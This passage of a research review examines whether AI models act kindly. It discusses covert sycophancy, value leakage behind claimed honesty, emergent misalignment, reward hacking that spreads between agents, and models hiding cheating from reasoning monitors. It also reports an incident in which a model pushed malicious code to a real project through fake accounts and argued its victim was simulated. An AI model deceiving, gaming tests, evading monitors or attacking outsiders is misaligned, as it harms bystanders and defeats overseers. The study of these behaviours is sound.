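To rank the options, Wang and colleagues used the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each option a score and assumes that the chance of one beating another depends only on the difference between their scores. On the Elo scale, familiar from chess, if option i scores D points more than option j, then

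P(i over j) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

Each model's favourite and least favourite kinds of question were typically more than 600 points apart. Under the Elo formula, a gap of 600 points means the model is expected to prefer the higher-rated kind about 97% of the time (1/(1 + 10^(−1.5))).

The models avoided tedium. At the same length of output, they chose the shorter version of a task more often when the task was dull (such as sorting words or converting temperatures) than when it was creative (such as inventing metaphors). The effect was stronger in more capable models. Nearly all the models also preferred "leisure" questions to questions that people really ask. Wang and colleagues wrote the leisure questions to elicit the kind of text models produce when free to write anything, which is mostly contemplative essays.

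Models also avoided questions whose honest answer the user would not want to hear. A high rating for "uncomfortable truth" lowered a question's score by 310 points, so a model would pick it over an otherwise identical question only about 14% of the time. Wang and colleagues call this covert sycophancy, because the model avoids displeasing the user by not answering at all. A person might avoid such a question for fear of a bad reaction or to spare the asker's feelings, and we can't tell from the choice alone which motive is closer to the model's.

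Some of the preferences look more like concern for others. Models favoured questions from people who sounded distressed. They also favoured questions where a good answer could help a lot, by 204 points, which means they picked them about 76% of the time. But models assigned the labels for distress and potential benefit, and they often disagreed with one another. Several models also had a strong bias towards one position on the page, which the scores had to correct for. The experiments measured which task a model chooses rather than whether it shares, since a model that picked a distressed person's question gave up only the other question.

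### Values that influence other work

*Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) looks for the influence of models' values in tasks where the user wanted those values to play no part. It defines value leakage as a model's values influencing its answer against the user's explicit or implied wishes. The leakage is covert if someone who believed the model's statements would think the answer was unbiased.

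In the main test, a user asks for the most accurate estimate of a quantity, such as the number of spots on all living giraffes. The user also mentions a bet that will send a donation to a good cause if the estimate is above a certain threshold and to a bad cause if it is below. Another version of the prompt reverses the rule. Since the number of spots doesn't depend on the bet, a consistent difference between the two sets of estimates shows that the donation influenced the answers.

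Most models showed some bias towards the good cause. In one run, an estimate below 40 million would send the money to the good cause. Claude Opus 4.6 began at 54 million, moved to 52.6, 48 and 41 million, and settled on 36 million. A summary of its reasoning repeatedly described its estimates as honest. Qwen and Gemini models more often wrote openly that they were aiming for a donation to the good cause.

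This is better evidence than a stated ranking that a value affects behaviour, because the user had asked for accuracy and the model departed from it. But it was the user who got a worse estimate, and the model again gave up nothing of its own. Some of the values that affected answers were also less benevolent. Claude Opus 4.8 gave a lower probability that an AI investment bubble would burst when the user was thinking of investing in Anthropic, which develops Claude, than when the user was considering OpenAI. GPT models were less biased in these tests, but Betley and colleagues point out that these models may either keep their values out of their answers or have weaker values.

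In an exploratory experiment, models also put more effort into completing a money transfer when they favoured the recipient. This seems to conflict with Zhou and Ackerman's finding that preferred outcomes do not improve a model's work. Models may respond to a clear contrast between good and bad but not to the finer steps in their rankings, which could explain both results. Both the donation bet and the harmful prize that lowered the quality of the entries in Zhou and Ackerman's study have such a contrast.

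### Whether models can report their own reasons

If models could explain their choices accurately, researchers could find out whether a model gave out of concern for the recipient by asking it. In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) tested how accurately models explain simpler decisions. Four families of models, each tested with and without extended reasoning, chose between two drugs, two policies or two software products. Each option had low, medium or high ratings on four attributes, such as a drug's efficacy and safety. The models also said which attribute mattered most to their choice.

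Freedman and Toni used 400 such problems per theme to estimate how much weight each model gave to each attribute. These weights predicted 80.4% of choices on new problems. The attribute a model named matched the decisive one, according to the weights, only 61% of the time. This rate ranged from 37% to 85% depending on the model and theme. Some of the mismatches may come from errors in the estimated weights, especially when two attributes mattered almost equally. Still, the result is a reason to infer a model's values from many varied choices instead of from its own explanation.

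*Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue* (Wu and Shi, November 2026) suggests that such explanations may be too flattering. Wu and Shi had a small Gemma 4 model rate the motives of a fictional doctor who reports a colleague's fraudulent billing. They compared its ratings with readings of its internal activity from statistical detectors trained on texts that state a person's motive. On a scale where 0 matches texts about self-interest and 1 matches texts about concern for others, the model rated the doctor at 0.79 when he reported the fraud inside the clinic, but the internal reading was 0.05. Its ratings of self-interest and intent to harm showed no clear gap of this kind.

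Wu and Shi asked about somebody else's motives, so their result applies to a model's account of its own generosity only if the model overstates its own virtue in the same way. This is plausible, since developers train models to describe themselves as helpful, but Wu and Shi did not test it.

### What a test of costly sharing would need

To measure sharing directly, researchers need something that a model demonstrably prefers to keep. Points and imaginary dollars don't qualify, but Wang and colleagues found an aversion to tedium, so freedom from tedious work might. The model doesn't have to suffer from boredom, as long as it reliably chooses other work when nothing else is at stake.

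Suppose a model prefers writing an essay to sorting a long list by 600 Elo points, so it picks the sorting only 3% of the time. Researchers then offer the same choice, except that completing the sorting now sends real help to a stranger who will never know who provided it. If the model picks the sorting 15% of the time, the gap has shrunk to 300 points, so the model values the help at 300 points. If it picks the sorting half the time, it values the help at the full 600. Repeating the test with longer lists would show how quickly the model's willingness to help falls as the amount of sorting increases.

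Slight kindness would be easier to detect where the model gives up almost nothing by helping. If the stranger's benefit is worth only 50 points to the model and the gap between the two tasks is 600 points, the benefit would raise the model's rate of helping from 3% to 4%. Researchers would need about 5,600 choices with the benefit and as many without it to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. If the model were otherwise indifferent between the tasks, the same benefit would raise the rate from 50% to 57%, and about 760 choices of each kind would be enough.

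Researchers would also need to rule out several other explanations. In some trials, the prompt should describe a payment of the same size that benefits nobody, in case the model just prefers options that mention money or rewards. The stranger should not be the user, and the user should say that either task is fine, so that the model doesn't help out of obedience or refuse out of loyalty. The researchers should reverse the order of the options, let the model answer "no preference", and repeat the test in several working contexts. The help must also be real, and the model needs some way to check this. Otherwise, a generous choice could be due to evaluation awareness, the model's recognition that it may be in a test.

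Wang and colleagues had no human comparison group, so comparing models with people would require giving people the same test. Even then, an Elo point might not mean the same thing for a model as for a person, because each scale depends on how consistently the chooser answers. It would be fairer to start with tasks between which each chooser is indifferent, then compare the proportion of helpful choices each gives up as the list gets longer.

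## How training carries over to situations unlike the training

If a model gave up something it preferred to help a stranger, that would show only how it behaves in that kind of test. Training has the same limit. Developers can check a model's behavior on the cases they train it on, but it will meet other cases, and more than one rule may explain everything it did in training.

Suppose a developer trains a model on 10,000 conversations in which a person in need asks for help, the model helps, and a rater approves. The model might have learned to help those in need, to help those who will rate it, or to do what a kind character would do. All three rules produce the same 10,000 replies.

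| Situation | "Help those in need" | "Help those who will rate me" | "Do what a kind character would do" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person in need who will rate the reply | Helps | Helps | Helps |
| Powerless person in need, nobody rating | Helps | Has no reason to help | Helps |
| Farm animals in need, nobody rating | Helps | Has no reason to help | May not help, since kind people in human writing mostly eat meat |

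More approvals would not show which rule the model has learned. For any two rules,

odds after training = odds before training × (probability of the record under one rule ÷ probability under the other)

Both rules predict the record with certainty here, so the likelihood ratio is 1, and odds of 3 to 1 stay at 3 to 1 however many conversations the record contains. Real training doesn't pick one rule from a list, and a model may end up with a mixture, but we couldn't detect the mixture from the record either.

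Training can't reward a reply that nobody rates, so developers can't train directly on unrated cases. They can make a conversation look unobserved and score it afterwards, but this works only if the model can't tell. A model that can tell when it is being evaluated might learn to help whenever somebody could be rating, and that rule would fit the training record as well as a rule of helping whether or not anyone is rating.

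Models can also learn much shallower rules. *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that larger models cooperated at or near 100% in the prisoner's dilemma whenever the options were labelled "Cooperate" and "Defect", whatever the payoffs. When the labels were "Circle" and "Square", all four models tested mixed the two options erratically. A model could therefore pass many tests of kindness just by choosing the nicer word.

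### A narrow lesson in bad code

The best-known evidence that training can carry over widely concerns bad conduct. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained security holes, and they published the work in *Nature* in January 2026. According to Nature Asia's press release *Artificial intelligence* (2026), the retrained model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave misaligned answers to about 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to code, compared with 0% for the original model. Some answers suggested that AI should enslave humans. Betley and colleagues call the effect emergent misalignment.

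The 20% comes from eight questions that the researchers selected. On a wider set of 48 questions fixed in advance, the rate was 6%, as Nadaf (2026) points out in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*. In a control experiment, the training data presented nearly identical insecure code as material for a security course, and the broad misalignment largely disappeared. The difference must therefore have come from what the request implied about the person writing the answer.

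That result fits the view of Marks and colleagues that post-training selects a character. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) gives the reasoning behind this view. An assistant that slips security holes into a user's code is probably malicious or sarcastic, so training on such code strengthens those traits, and they show up in answers on other subjects. The main alternative explanation is that training changes whatever helps with the narrow task, and some of those changes happen to affect unrelated behaviour.

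Evidence from inside the models mostly supports the character view. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) describes a "toxic persona" feature, a pattern of internal activity that appears when a model reads quotations from morally questionable characters. Misalignment rises when this pattern is strengthened and falls when it is weakened. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues strengthened or weakened individual features in four open-weight models. They raised misalignment rates in well-behaved models to up to 62% and brought misaligned models almost back to normal.

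Nadaf looked for the relevant patterns in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model before any harmful training. He gave the model the same text, attributed first to a reckless speaker and then to a careful one, and recorded how its activity differed. Removing this difference throughout the harmful training cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing a random pattern of the same size changed nothing. Adding the difference to the untouched model made up to 45.4% of its answers misaligned. Bad advice on several subjects is stronger evidence of a bad adviser than the same amount on one, and spreading a fixed amount of bad data over four subjects also caused more misalignment than the by-product view would suggest.

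This case has gaps, however. Removing the pattern also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad behaviour, so it may have blocked learning from that training altogether. In Nadaf's own training runs on code, models trained on the security-course version gave slightly more misaligned answers (4.5% to 8.0%) than those trained on the plain insecure code (1.8% to 5.2%), the reverse of the original finding. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that misalignment varies across questions and is partly predictable from the model's internal activity before the harmful training. *Persona-Model Collapse* suggests that such training also damages a model's ability to keep different characters distinct. Nor had GPT-4o simply become a consistent villain, since about 80% of its answers were not misaligned even on the eight selected questions.

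None of these experiments measured sharing. But if training a model to behave badly in one narrow area can make it behave badly elsewhere by changing the character it plays, training it to behave well in one area might also carry over. For example, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) cites work suggesting that training a model on one set of facts may make it more truthful about unrelated ones.

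### Training for good conduct

Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, trained a small Gemma model on the repeated prisoner's dilemma with several kinds of reward. Each player received 3 points if both cooperated and 1 if both defected. If only one defected, that player received 4 points and the other received none. The opponent copied the model's last move.

The model learned to defect when its reward was its own points, and to cooperate when its reward was both players' points added together. Another version lost 3 points whenever it defected against a player who had just cooperated, and otherwise received nothing. It soon stopped defecting against such players and came to cooperate in general, although the reward did not require that.

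The researchers then tested the models in four other games, with new labels for the options. The model trained on the joint total cooperated almost every time, even in a game where defecting would have raised the total. The payoffs of the training game may explain this. Cooperating raised the joint total from 4 to 6 if the other player cooperated, and from 2 to 4 if the other player defected. Since cooperating always added 2, "maximise the joint total" and "always cooperate" fit the training record equally well, and the model apparently learned the second rule although the developers had rewarded the first.

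The model trained not to betray cooperators followed that rule in all the new games, but it mostly defected against players who had just defected. This kind of rule doesn't protect those who have no means of cooperating, such as babies and animals, because they can't earn good treatment by cooperating first.

*Pedagogical Games* tested models in situations less like their training. It trained them with moral rewards on purely numerical games, then placed them in interactive settings with unrelated content. Harmful actions fell by up to 35%, but only after training on repeated public goods games, not after training on two-player games of reciprocity. One possible reason is that a contribution to a public pool benefits everyone in the group, including those who gave nothing, whereas reciprocity games teach models how to treat partners who can respond in kind. If so, the choice of training game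 matters a great deal for how models treat the powerless.

Training on moral reasoning has had mixed results. *MoralReason* (2025) rewarded models for following a particular ethical theory and tested them on dilemmas outside the training set. A model trained on duty-based ethics raised its score for that theory by 0.45, to 0.66, and training on utilitarianism also carried over. Virtue ethics, which asks what a person of good character would do, carried over poorly. This casts some doubt on the hope that a model can learn to do what a kind character would do and apply that everywhere, though the test covered only choices in written dilemmas.

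Selfish training doesn't always carry over either. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) trained GPT-4o on choices generated from a formula that counted only the model's own payoff. In the ultimatum game, the model still proposed equal splits, possibly to avoid refusal, since its expectations of the other player were high.

In *You Only Align Once*, Hsing, Zheng and colleagues (2026) report the most striking positive result. They trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on conversations from a team version of the prisoner's dilemma, keeping only examples in which the speaker argued for cooperation on principle, whatever the other team had done. They then put 100 copies of the model in Sugarscape, the survival simulation mentioned earlier, and instructed the copies to act as exploiters. Each agent needed both sugar and spice to live, but half used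 up sugar quickly and the other half spice.

| | Without the training | With the training |
|---|---|---|
| Encounters that ended in a completed trade | 21.6% | 91.5% |
| Deaths from old age instead of starvation | 13% | 85% |

Both groups had the same exploiter instructions, so the training held up against a prompt that opposed it. Few of the dispositions described so far were that robust. But the trades helped both sides, so an agent that wanted only to survive would have benefited from making them too. The result shows that cooperative habits can carry over to a new setting, but not whether the agents would have fed a neighbour with nothing to trade.

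### Changing fairness from the inside

Training changes a model's weights, the connection strengths that stay fixed once training ends. Researchers can also leave the weights unchanged and alter the model's activity while it makes a choice. Fan, Murugan and colleagues (2026) did this in *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations*, with Llama 3.3 70B as the responder in an ultimatum game to divide 100 tokens.

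They first recorded the model's activity at layer 48 of its 80 layers as it accepted some offers and refused others. A simple classifier then found the direction that best separated the two. Its accuracy was 82% on new trials from this game and a gambling task. To steer the model, they added a multiple of that direction to its activity:

new activity = old activity + λ × direction

The lowest offer the model would accept changed with λ. Without steering, it accepted offers above about 30 tokens. The researchers aimed for thresholds between 30 and 60, and the threshold moved in the intended direction, though less and less at the extremes. Prompts also shifted the threshold. Telling the model to be altruistic lowered it to about 10, and worked examples moved it anywhere from about 10 to 40.

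Fan and colleagues treat accepting an offer as a sign of altruism. But a purely selfish responder would also accept a low offer. In the Fehr–Schmidt formula, a responder accepts an offer of s tokens, where s is no more than 50, if s − α(100 − 2s) is above zero. The threshold is therefore

lowest acceptable offer = 100α / (1 + 2α)

The threshold is 30 when α is 0.75 and 10 when α is 0.125. It depends only on α, the dislike of being behind. How much a person gives away depends on β, the dislike of being ahead, which this experiment did not measure.

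Even α cannot explain a threshold of 60, because the formula predicts that everyone accepts an even split. The classifier learned from acceptances and refusals, so the direction it found may partly be a general tendency to say yes or no. A good check would be to apply the same direction while the model plays the dictator game. If gifts rose along with acceptances, the direction would be related to regard for the other player.

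In the experiment, the same weights produced very different standards of fairness, depending on the activity that the prompt or the researchers set off. Training seems to set a default and a range, and the situation determines where in that range the model ends up. A disposition also doesn't seem to sit in one removable part of the weights. Nadaf tried three ways of editing misalignment out of a trained model's weights, and none removed it.

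### When a teammate cheats

If the situation matters that much, other agents could change a model's conduct too. Vaid (2026) tested this in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, with 17 experiments and 20,111 agents. Each agent had to solve a programming problem with a faulty test that no correct solution could pass. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass the test, and told agents to report a task they could not complete. In the team versions, agents could see code their teammates had submitted, usually labeled to show whether the system had accepted it.

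The figures below come from several of the experiments, all with the model gpt-5.6-luna.

| What the agent saw | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing, working alone | 7% |
| Nothing, but a sentence said that code passing the tests is accepted | 44% |
| A team record with only honest work | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, marked as accepted | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the decision | 68% |
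| A cheat that an AI reviewer had almost always rejected | 34% |

Seeing a teammate's cheat gives an agent both permission and a method, since the teammate's code shows how to pass a test that honest code fails. Permission seems to matter a lot, because agents copied the same cheat far more often when the record marked it as accepted. The method matters too, because agents also copied cheats marked as rejected. Among agents working alone, a working cheat with no name attached raised the number who cheated only from 4 to 12 out of 60.

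The agents resemble the people in public goods games who contribute only as long as others do. Vaid instead compares their behavior with research showing that people follow what they see others do, and keep a rule less strictly after seeing someone break it with approval. A person who stops contributing because others free-ride is partly protecting herself, since she would lose points by continuing. Vaid's agents lost nothing when a teammate cheated, so self-protection can't explain why they joined in. These experiments had no human group, so they do not show whether people would have copied the cheat as often.

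The spread of cheating had limits. On one programming problem, in networks of 256 agents, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat were more likely to cheat on a new task in the same conversation (70%, compared with 32% of those that had not). But when a fresh agent took over with only the first one's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%.

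The effect of good examples fades in a similar way. In *Social Catalysts, Not Moral Agents*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 play public goods games alongside programs that always contributed everything. With two such programs in a group of ten, contributions rose over the rounds instead of falling. The models then played once with nine strangers, keeping only a summary of their beliefs. Having played with the generous programs made no significant difference to how much they gave. Those around a model can evidently change its behavior for better or worse, but most of the change seems to last only as long as the conversation.

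Training affects how readily a model copies other agents' cheating. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in Vaid's experiments, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Vaid cautions that the ranking of models may depend on the setting, since another study found that Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5. Warnings from honest agents also reduced cheating, but mainly when they came early. When the cheat had no label, a warning cut cheating from 54 to 18 out of 84. Once the record showed the cheat as accepted, 82% of agents still cheated after the same warning.

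### Kind text and rewards for success

One argument for expecting kindness from AI is that human writing is full of people helping one another, and raters prefer considerate replies. If training selects a considerate character, the AI should also behave well in cases no rater saw.

Training text alone does not seem to determine whether a model will share with the weak. Developers train their models on much the same body of human writing, and Affonso found that the models play competitive games alike. Yet they cooperate at very different rates, as mentioned earlier, and a cooperative model does not necessarily bargain for less. Vetter and colleagues found that training on human-written documents about misaligned characters did not reliably make models misaligned, while training on question-and-answer pairs made from the same material did. Documents about cruelty or kindness may therefore do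 little to make a model cruel or kind.

*Social Priors* shows that training text about the people a model will deal with can affect how it behaves. The study trained copies of a Qwen model on synthetic articles about AI users. The articles covered the same 1,625 scenarios, but the users wanted to help others in one set and exploit them in another. In a dictator game, copies trained on articles about helpful users gave more to a user on average, although the copies trained on articles about exploitative users varied a lot. In the shared-lake simulation, a single agent trained on the exploitative set ruined the fishery for all 15 groups it joined. The models' beliefs about users shifted even when such articles made up only 1% of the training text.

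Training on the kinder articles helped less. Groups made up only of agents trained on them kept the fish alive in 6 of 15 runs, while groups of the original model did so in all 5. In this test, at least, training text damaged cooperation more easily than it improved it.

The opposing argument is that rewarding models for completing tasks gradually makes them less kind. Tennant and colleagues' model learned to defect when they rewarded it for its own points, even though mutual cooperation would have earned it 3 points a round instead of 1. Vaid also cites research in which cheating learned on some tasks spread to unrelated ones. In another study Vaid cites, researchers based part of the training reward on a monitor that read the models' reasoning. Under strong training pressure, the models kept cheating but wrote reasoning that hid their intention.

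Such rewards don't have to punish kindness directly. Suppose a shortcut that harms someone adds g to the task reward, and raters who notice the harm, with probability p, take off L. The shortcut pays on average if

g > p × L

If a shortcut adds 1 to the reward and being noticed subtracts 5, the shortcut raises the expected reward whenever raters notice it less than 20% of the time. A customer who loses money will complain, so raters are fairly likely to notice. An animal, a stranger outside the conversation or a weaker AI system can't complain, so the chance that raters notice may be close to zero. Training would then favour roughly the rule "help those who will rate me", with considerate treatment of people who can object and shortcuts at the expense of those who can't.

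How far this has happened in current models is unclear. Liu and colleagues followed small models through training and found that most of the fall in cooperation came when developers trained them on example answers, before any rewards. But the most capable models have had far more practice on rewarded tasks. Developers of commercial agents also have a reason to loosen ethical constraints. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025) notes that these constraints can encourage cooperation but may leave models easier for selfish agents to exploit.

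The argument about rewards has more direct experimental support than the other argument, but it does not show that erosion is permanent. Tennant and colleagues rewarded some models for their own points during the first half of training and for moral conduct during the second. In later tests, these models behaved much like those given moral rewards throughout. The researchers did not try the opposite order, with moral rewards first. That would be a better test of whether kindness persists after training for success, particularly if the final game included a player who could neither cooperate nor retaliate.

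## What models did to others when the consequences were real

Nearly all the evidence so far comes from games, questionnaires and simulations, in which a selfish choice hurts nobody. In July 2026 a model had the chance to harm real strangers and tried to do so. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, was measuring the hacking skills of models including Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes the task as a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the model has to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network.

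Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project unrelated to the exercise, then created several fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it. It also tried to trick other AI coding assistants. The attempts failed, and AISI (2026) reports no real-world harm. According to its *Incident Report*, models took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs.

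The maintainer had no part in the exercise and had never dealt with Mythos 5. The case is closer to List's taking games than to an ordinary dictator game, because Mythos 5 only had to leave someone else's property alone, rather than give anything up for the maintainer.

AISI had made misconduct easy by deliberately giving the models internet access and turning off the safeguards that normally block hacking. Cyber Daily, a security news site, reports that AISI had also misconfigured the tasks, leaving them with no apparent solution, which it thinks pushed the models towards more transgressive ideas. AISI had not told the models to avoid manipulating people, because it was not clear at the time that models with alignment training needed that instruction. The software developer Willison was not surprised by the behaviour under these conditions.

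The conditions help explain why this happened in a hacking test and not in everyday use. They are a weaker excuse for the model, since someone with a stable reluctance to harm strangers wouldn't need a rule against it and would hold back even if the task turned out to be impossible. A better excuse would be that the model honestly mistook its targets for part of the test. Mythos 5 had called them "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that in August AISI still did not know when the agent had understood that its actions were real.

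### Replaying the attack with the facts added

Suppose an attack is worth G to an agent and does harm H if the target is a real person. If q is the probability the agent gives to the target being real, and w is the weight it puts on a stranger's interests, it attacks when

G > w × q × H

An attack can therefore come from a lack of concern for strangers (low w) or from a belief that there is no stranger to harm (low q). Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tried to distinguish these two causes by giving the model better information about the target.

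When a long task fills a model's working memory, software replaces the record with a summary, from which the model continues. The researchers took a summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and removed misleading words such as "persona". They then added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the exercise and that the internet was real. The model continued the task for up to 50 turns, while a simulator generated the websites' responses so that nobody could be harmed. Separately, the researchers asked the model whether attacking would hurt a real person and whether it was within the task's scope.

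With about four additions, Mythos 5 began to say more often than not that the attack would do harm and was out of scope. But even with all 16 additions, it continued to attack in all 25 runs, though the researchers also counted preparing to attack as attacking.

These results are hard to explain as an honest mistake, but the model may never have considered the harm while it was working. Depending on the model, the written reasoning mentioned harm to real people or systems in only 11% to 57% of the runs that included an attack. Such an agent might give strangers fair weight when someone brings them up and ignore them otherwise, so its concern would not help the maintainer unless someone happened to ask.

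Järviniemi and colleagues then added a section to the summary that said not to attack, and runs with an attack fell from 25 to 3. They find the remaining three concerning, but the size of the fall matters more for the question of how models treat the weak. The prohibition stopped Mythos 5 most of the time, although sixteen facts about the victim had made no difference. Similarly, most of the reasoning models in HarvestBench spared animals only when their instructions mentioned morality.

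Five other models (Claude Opus 4.8, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol) also attacked frequently in situations where they said an attack would harm real people. The gap depends partly on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap remained clear in Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5. Opus 5.5 never attacked. Models that stopped typically left their earlier action against the maintainer in place. Someone who realised halfway through that the target was a stranger ought at least to withdraw the malicious code.

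### Convenient reasons

When the researchers asked Mythos 5 whether the maintainer was real, it often answered no and gave bad reasons. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of invalid argument and counted how often each appeared.

| Argument that the maintainer was simulated | Share of answers | Why it fails |
|---|---|---|
| The project contains a settings file for an AI coding assistant | 90% | Many human programmers use such assistants |
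| The maintainer's profile invites contributions | 49% | So do the profiles of many real developers |
| A real exercise would never allow an attack on an outsider | 17% | It assumes that the attack was part of the exercise |
| The date is 2026 | 12% | It was 2026 |

The third argument is that the stranger must be fake, because a responsible tester would not let a model attack a real one. That moral rule is sound, but a model can evidently know it and still harm the person the rule protects.

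All the invalid arguments supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would have made the attack acceptable. Mythos 5 also gave that answer more often as the task went on, without new evidence for it. Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning" and think the likely motive was to finish the task. Less capable Anthropic models made fewer invalid arguments, so poor ability does not explain the behaviour.

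In the experiments that Vu and colleagues pooled, some people did something similar by choosing not to learn how their decisions affected others. They never had the answer, whereas Mythos 5 had it and argued its way to a different one.

Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training rewarded conclusions that let a model complete its task, whether or not they were true. This would be a case of the shortcut problem from the last section, because a maintainer outside the conversation cannot complain to whoever scores the run. Their evidence is indirect, since they did not have the details of Anthropic's training.

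### Newer models

One software project and one transcript cannot show how common such behaviour is, so Järviniemi and colleagues tested eight models on 100 simulated hacking challenges, each with a stated target and some unrelated outsiders. They recorded how often a model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider and, when it stopped short of that, the main grounds for stopping given in its reasoning.

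| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for stopping otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
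| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 both have a rate of 0%, but their dispositions probably differ. GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because it saw no workable attack, so its rate might rise if attacking became easier or the model more skilled. The rate did rise across OpenAI's models, from 0% for GPT-5.5 to 7% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 32% for GPT-6 Astra. Opus 4.8's rate may also be misleadingly low, because most of its runs hit a length limit before the challenge ended.

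Mythos 5.1 and GPT-5.5 almost never delivered an attack here, but both often attacked in the replays. Some of the difference arises because the replays counted preparation as well as delivery. The replays also started from a summary in which Mythos 5 had already chosen its victim and done most of the work on the attack. A model may be more willing to finish an attack than to begin one, much as Vaid's agents cheated far more readily once a teammate had shown them how.

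Anthropic's models improved a great deal after Mythos 5. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about the reason, which could be better training or a better ability to recognise a test.

### When a model knows it is in a test

Evaluation awareness, a model's suspicion that it is being tested, can change how the model behaves, and the test then fails to show how it behaves elsewhere. Mythos 5 considered that it might be in a test of its alignment in only 2% of its runs on the simulated challenges. The newer Anthropic models considered this much more often, so Järviniemi and colleagues do not attribute those models' better conduct to better alignment.

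The problem has since grown. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that when AISI tested a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2, the model considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

Suppose a model attacks nobody in 300 test runs. If its behaviour in tests is typical, its true rate of attack is very likely below 1%. But if it suspected a test in 96% of the runs, only 12 show how it behaves without that suspicion, and 12 runs without an attack are compatible with a true rate of up to 22%. Even those 12 may be less informative than they seem, because a model can recognise a test without writing that it has.

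A model can also behave worse when it suspects its surroundings are fake, because it then has no reason to think anyone will be harmed. GPT-6 Astra said in 89% of its runs that the results of its actions were fabricated. It was right, so its rate of 32% may overstate what it would do to real people. But in the July incident Mythos 5 treated real people as simulated, and OpenAI has found statements like Astra's in 0.76% of its own internal use of a model, where the work was real. A tester therefore can't dismiss bad conduct just because the model said nobody was real.

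Developers would like models to behave the same way whether or not they suspect a test, and Anthropic includes this in its published principles for Claude. It is hard to tell how close any model comes. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic found internal signs that awareness of a test had shaped a substantive choice in 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. But the company said little about whether this made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. One way to find out would be to weaken the internal pattern that signals a test and rerun the same scenarios.

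Tests with real consequences would avoid the problem, but testers have good reasons not to run them. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes tighter controls on internet access and live monitoring of test runs. These changes protect people like the maintainer, but they also mean future evidence will come mostly from simulations, which models are getting better at recognising.

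### Real money and real victims

*Project Vend* (2025), by Anthropic and Andon Labs, describes a relatively safe way to give a model real resources. Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. Customers talked it into giving discounts, it gave some goods away, and the shop lost money. The people who benefited were employees who had asked for a bargain, and the model was spending someone else's money. Generosity that depends on customers persuading the model would do little for an animal or a stranger who never talks to it.

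Researchers have compared hypothetical and real moral choices more directly in people. *What We Say and What We Do* (FeldmanHall et al., 2012) reports an experiment in which participants could keep money by letting another person receive electric shocks. People who faced the real choice kept much more money than people who only imagined it predicted they would keep. The gap narrowed when the imagined version described the situation in more detail.

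People do not always act more selfishly when the consequences are real. In *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys* (2018), Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets told participants that five mice were about to receive a painful shock unless they pressed a button to send it to a single mouse in another cage. No mouse received a shock, but the participants did not know this. When the mice were in front of them, 84% pressed the button, compared with 66% of those who only read about the choice. People's answers to other hypothetical dilemmas did not predict what they did with the real mice. We therefore cannot predict what people will do by applying a simple correction to what they say they would do, and presumably the same is true of models.

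The gap in Mythos 5 is between judging and acting, not between an imagined choice and a real one, because both halves of the replay experiment were simulated. The model also attacked in the original incident, which was real. In that test, 21% of its runs included an unsanctioned action, while 60% in the simulated challenges got as far as an attempted delivery. The tasks were too different for these figures to show whether the simulation exaggerated the problem. No study has given people the same task. Professional penetration testers might have left the maintainer alone, but they would also have had to consider the law.

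### Few incidents and limited abilities

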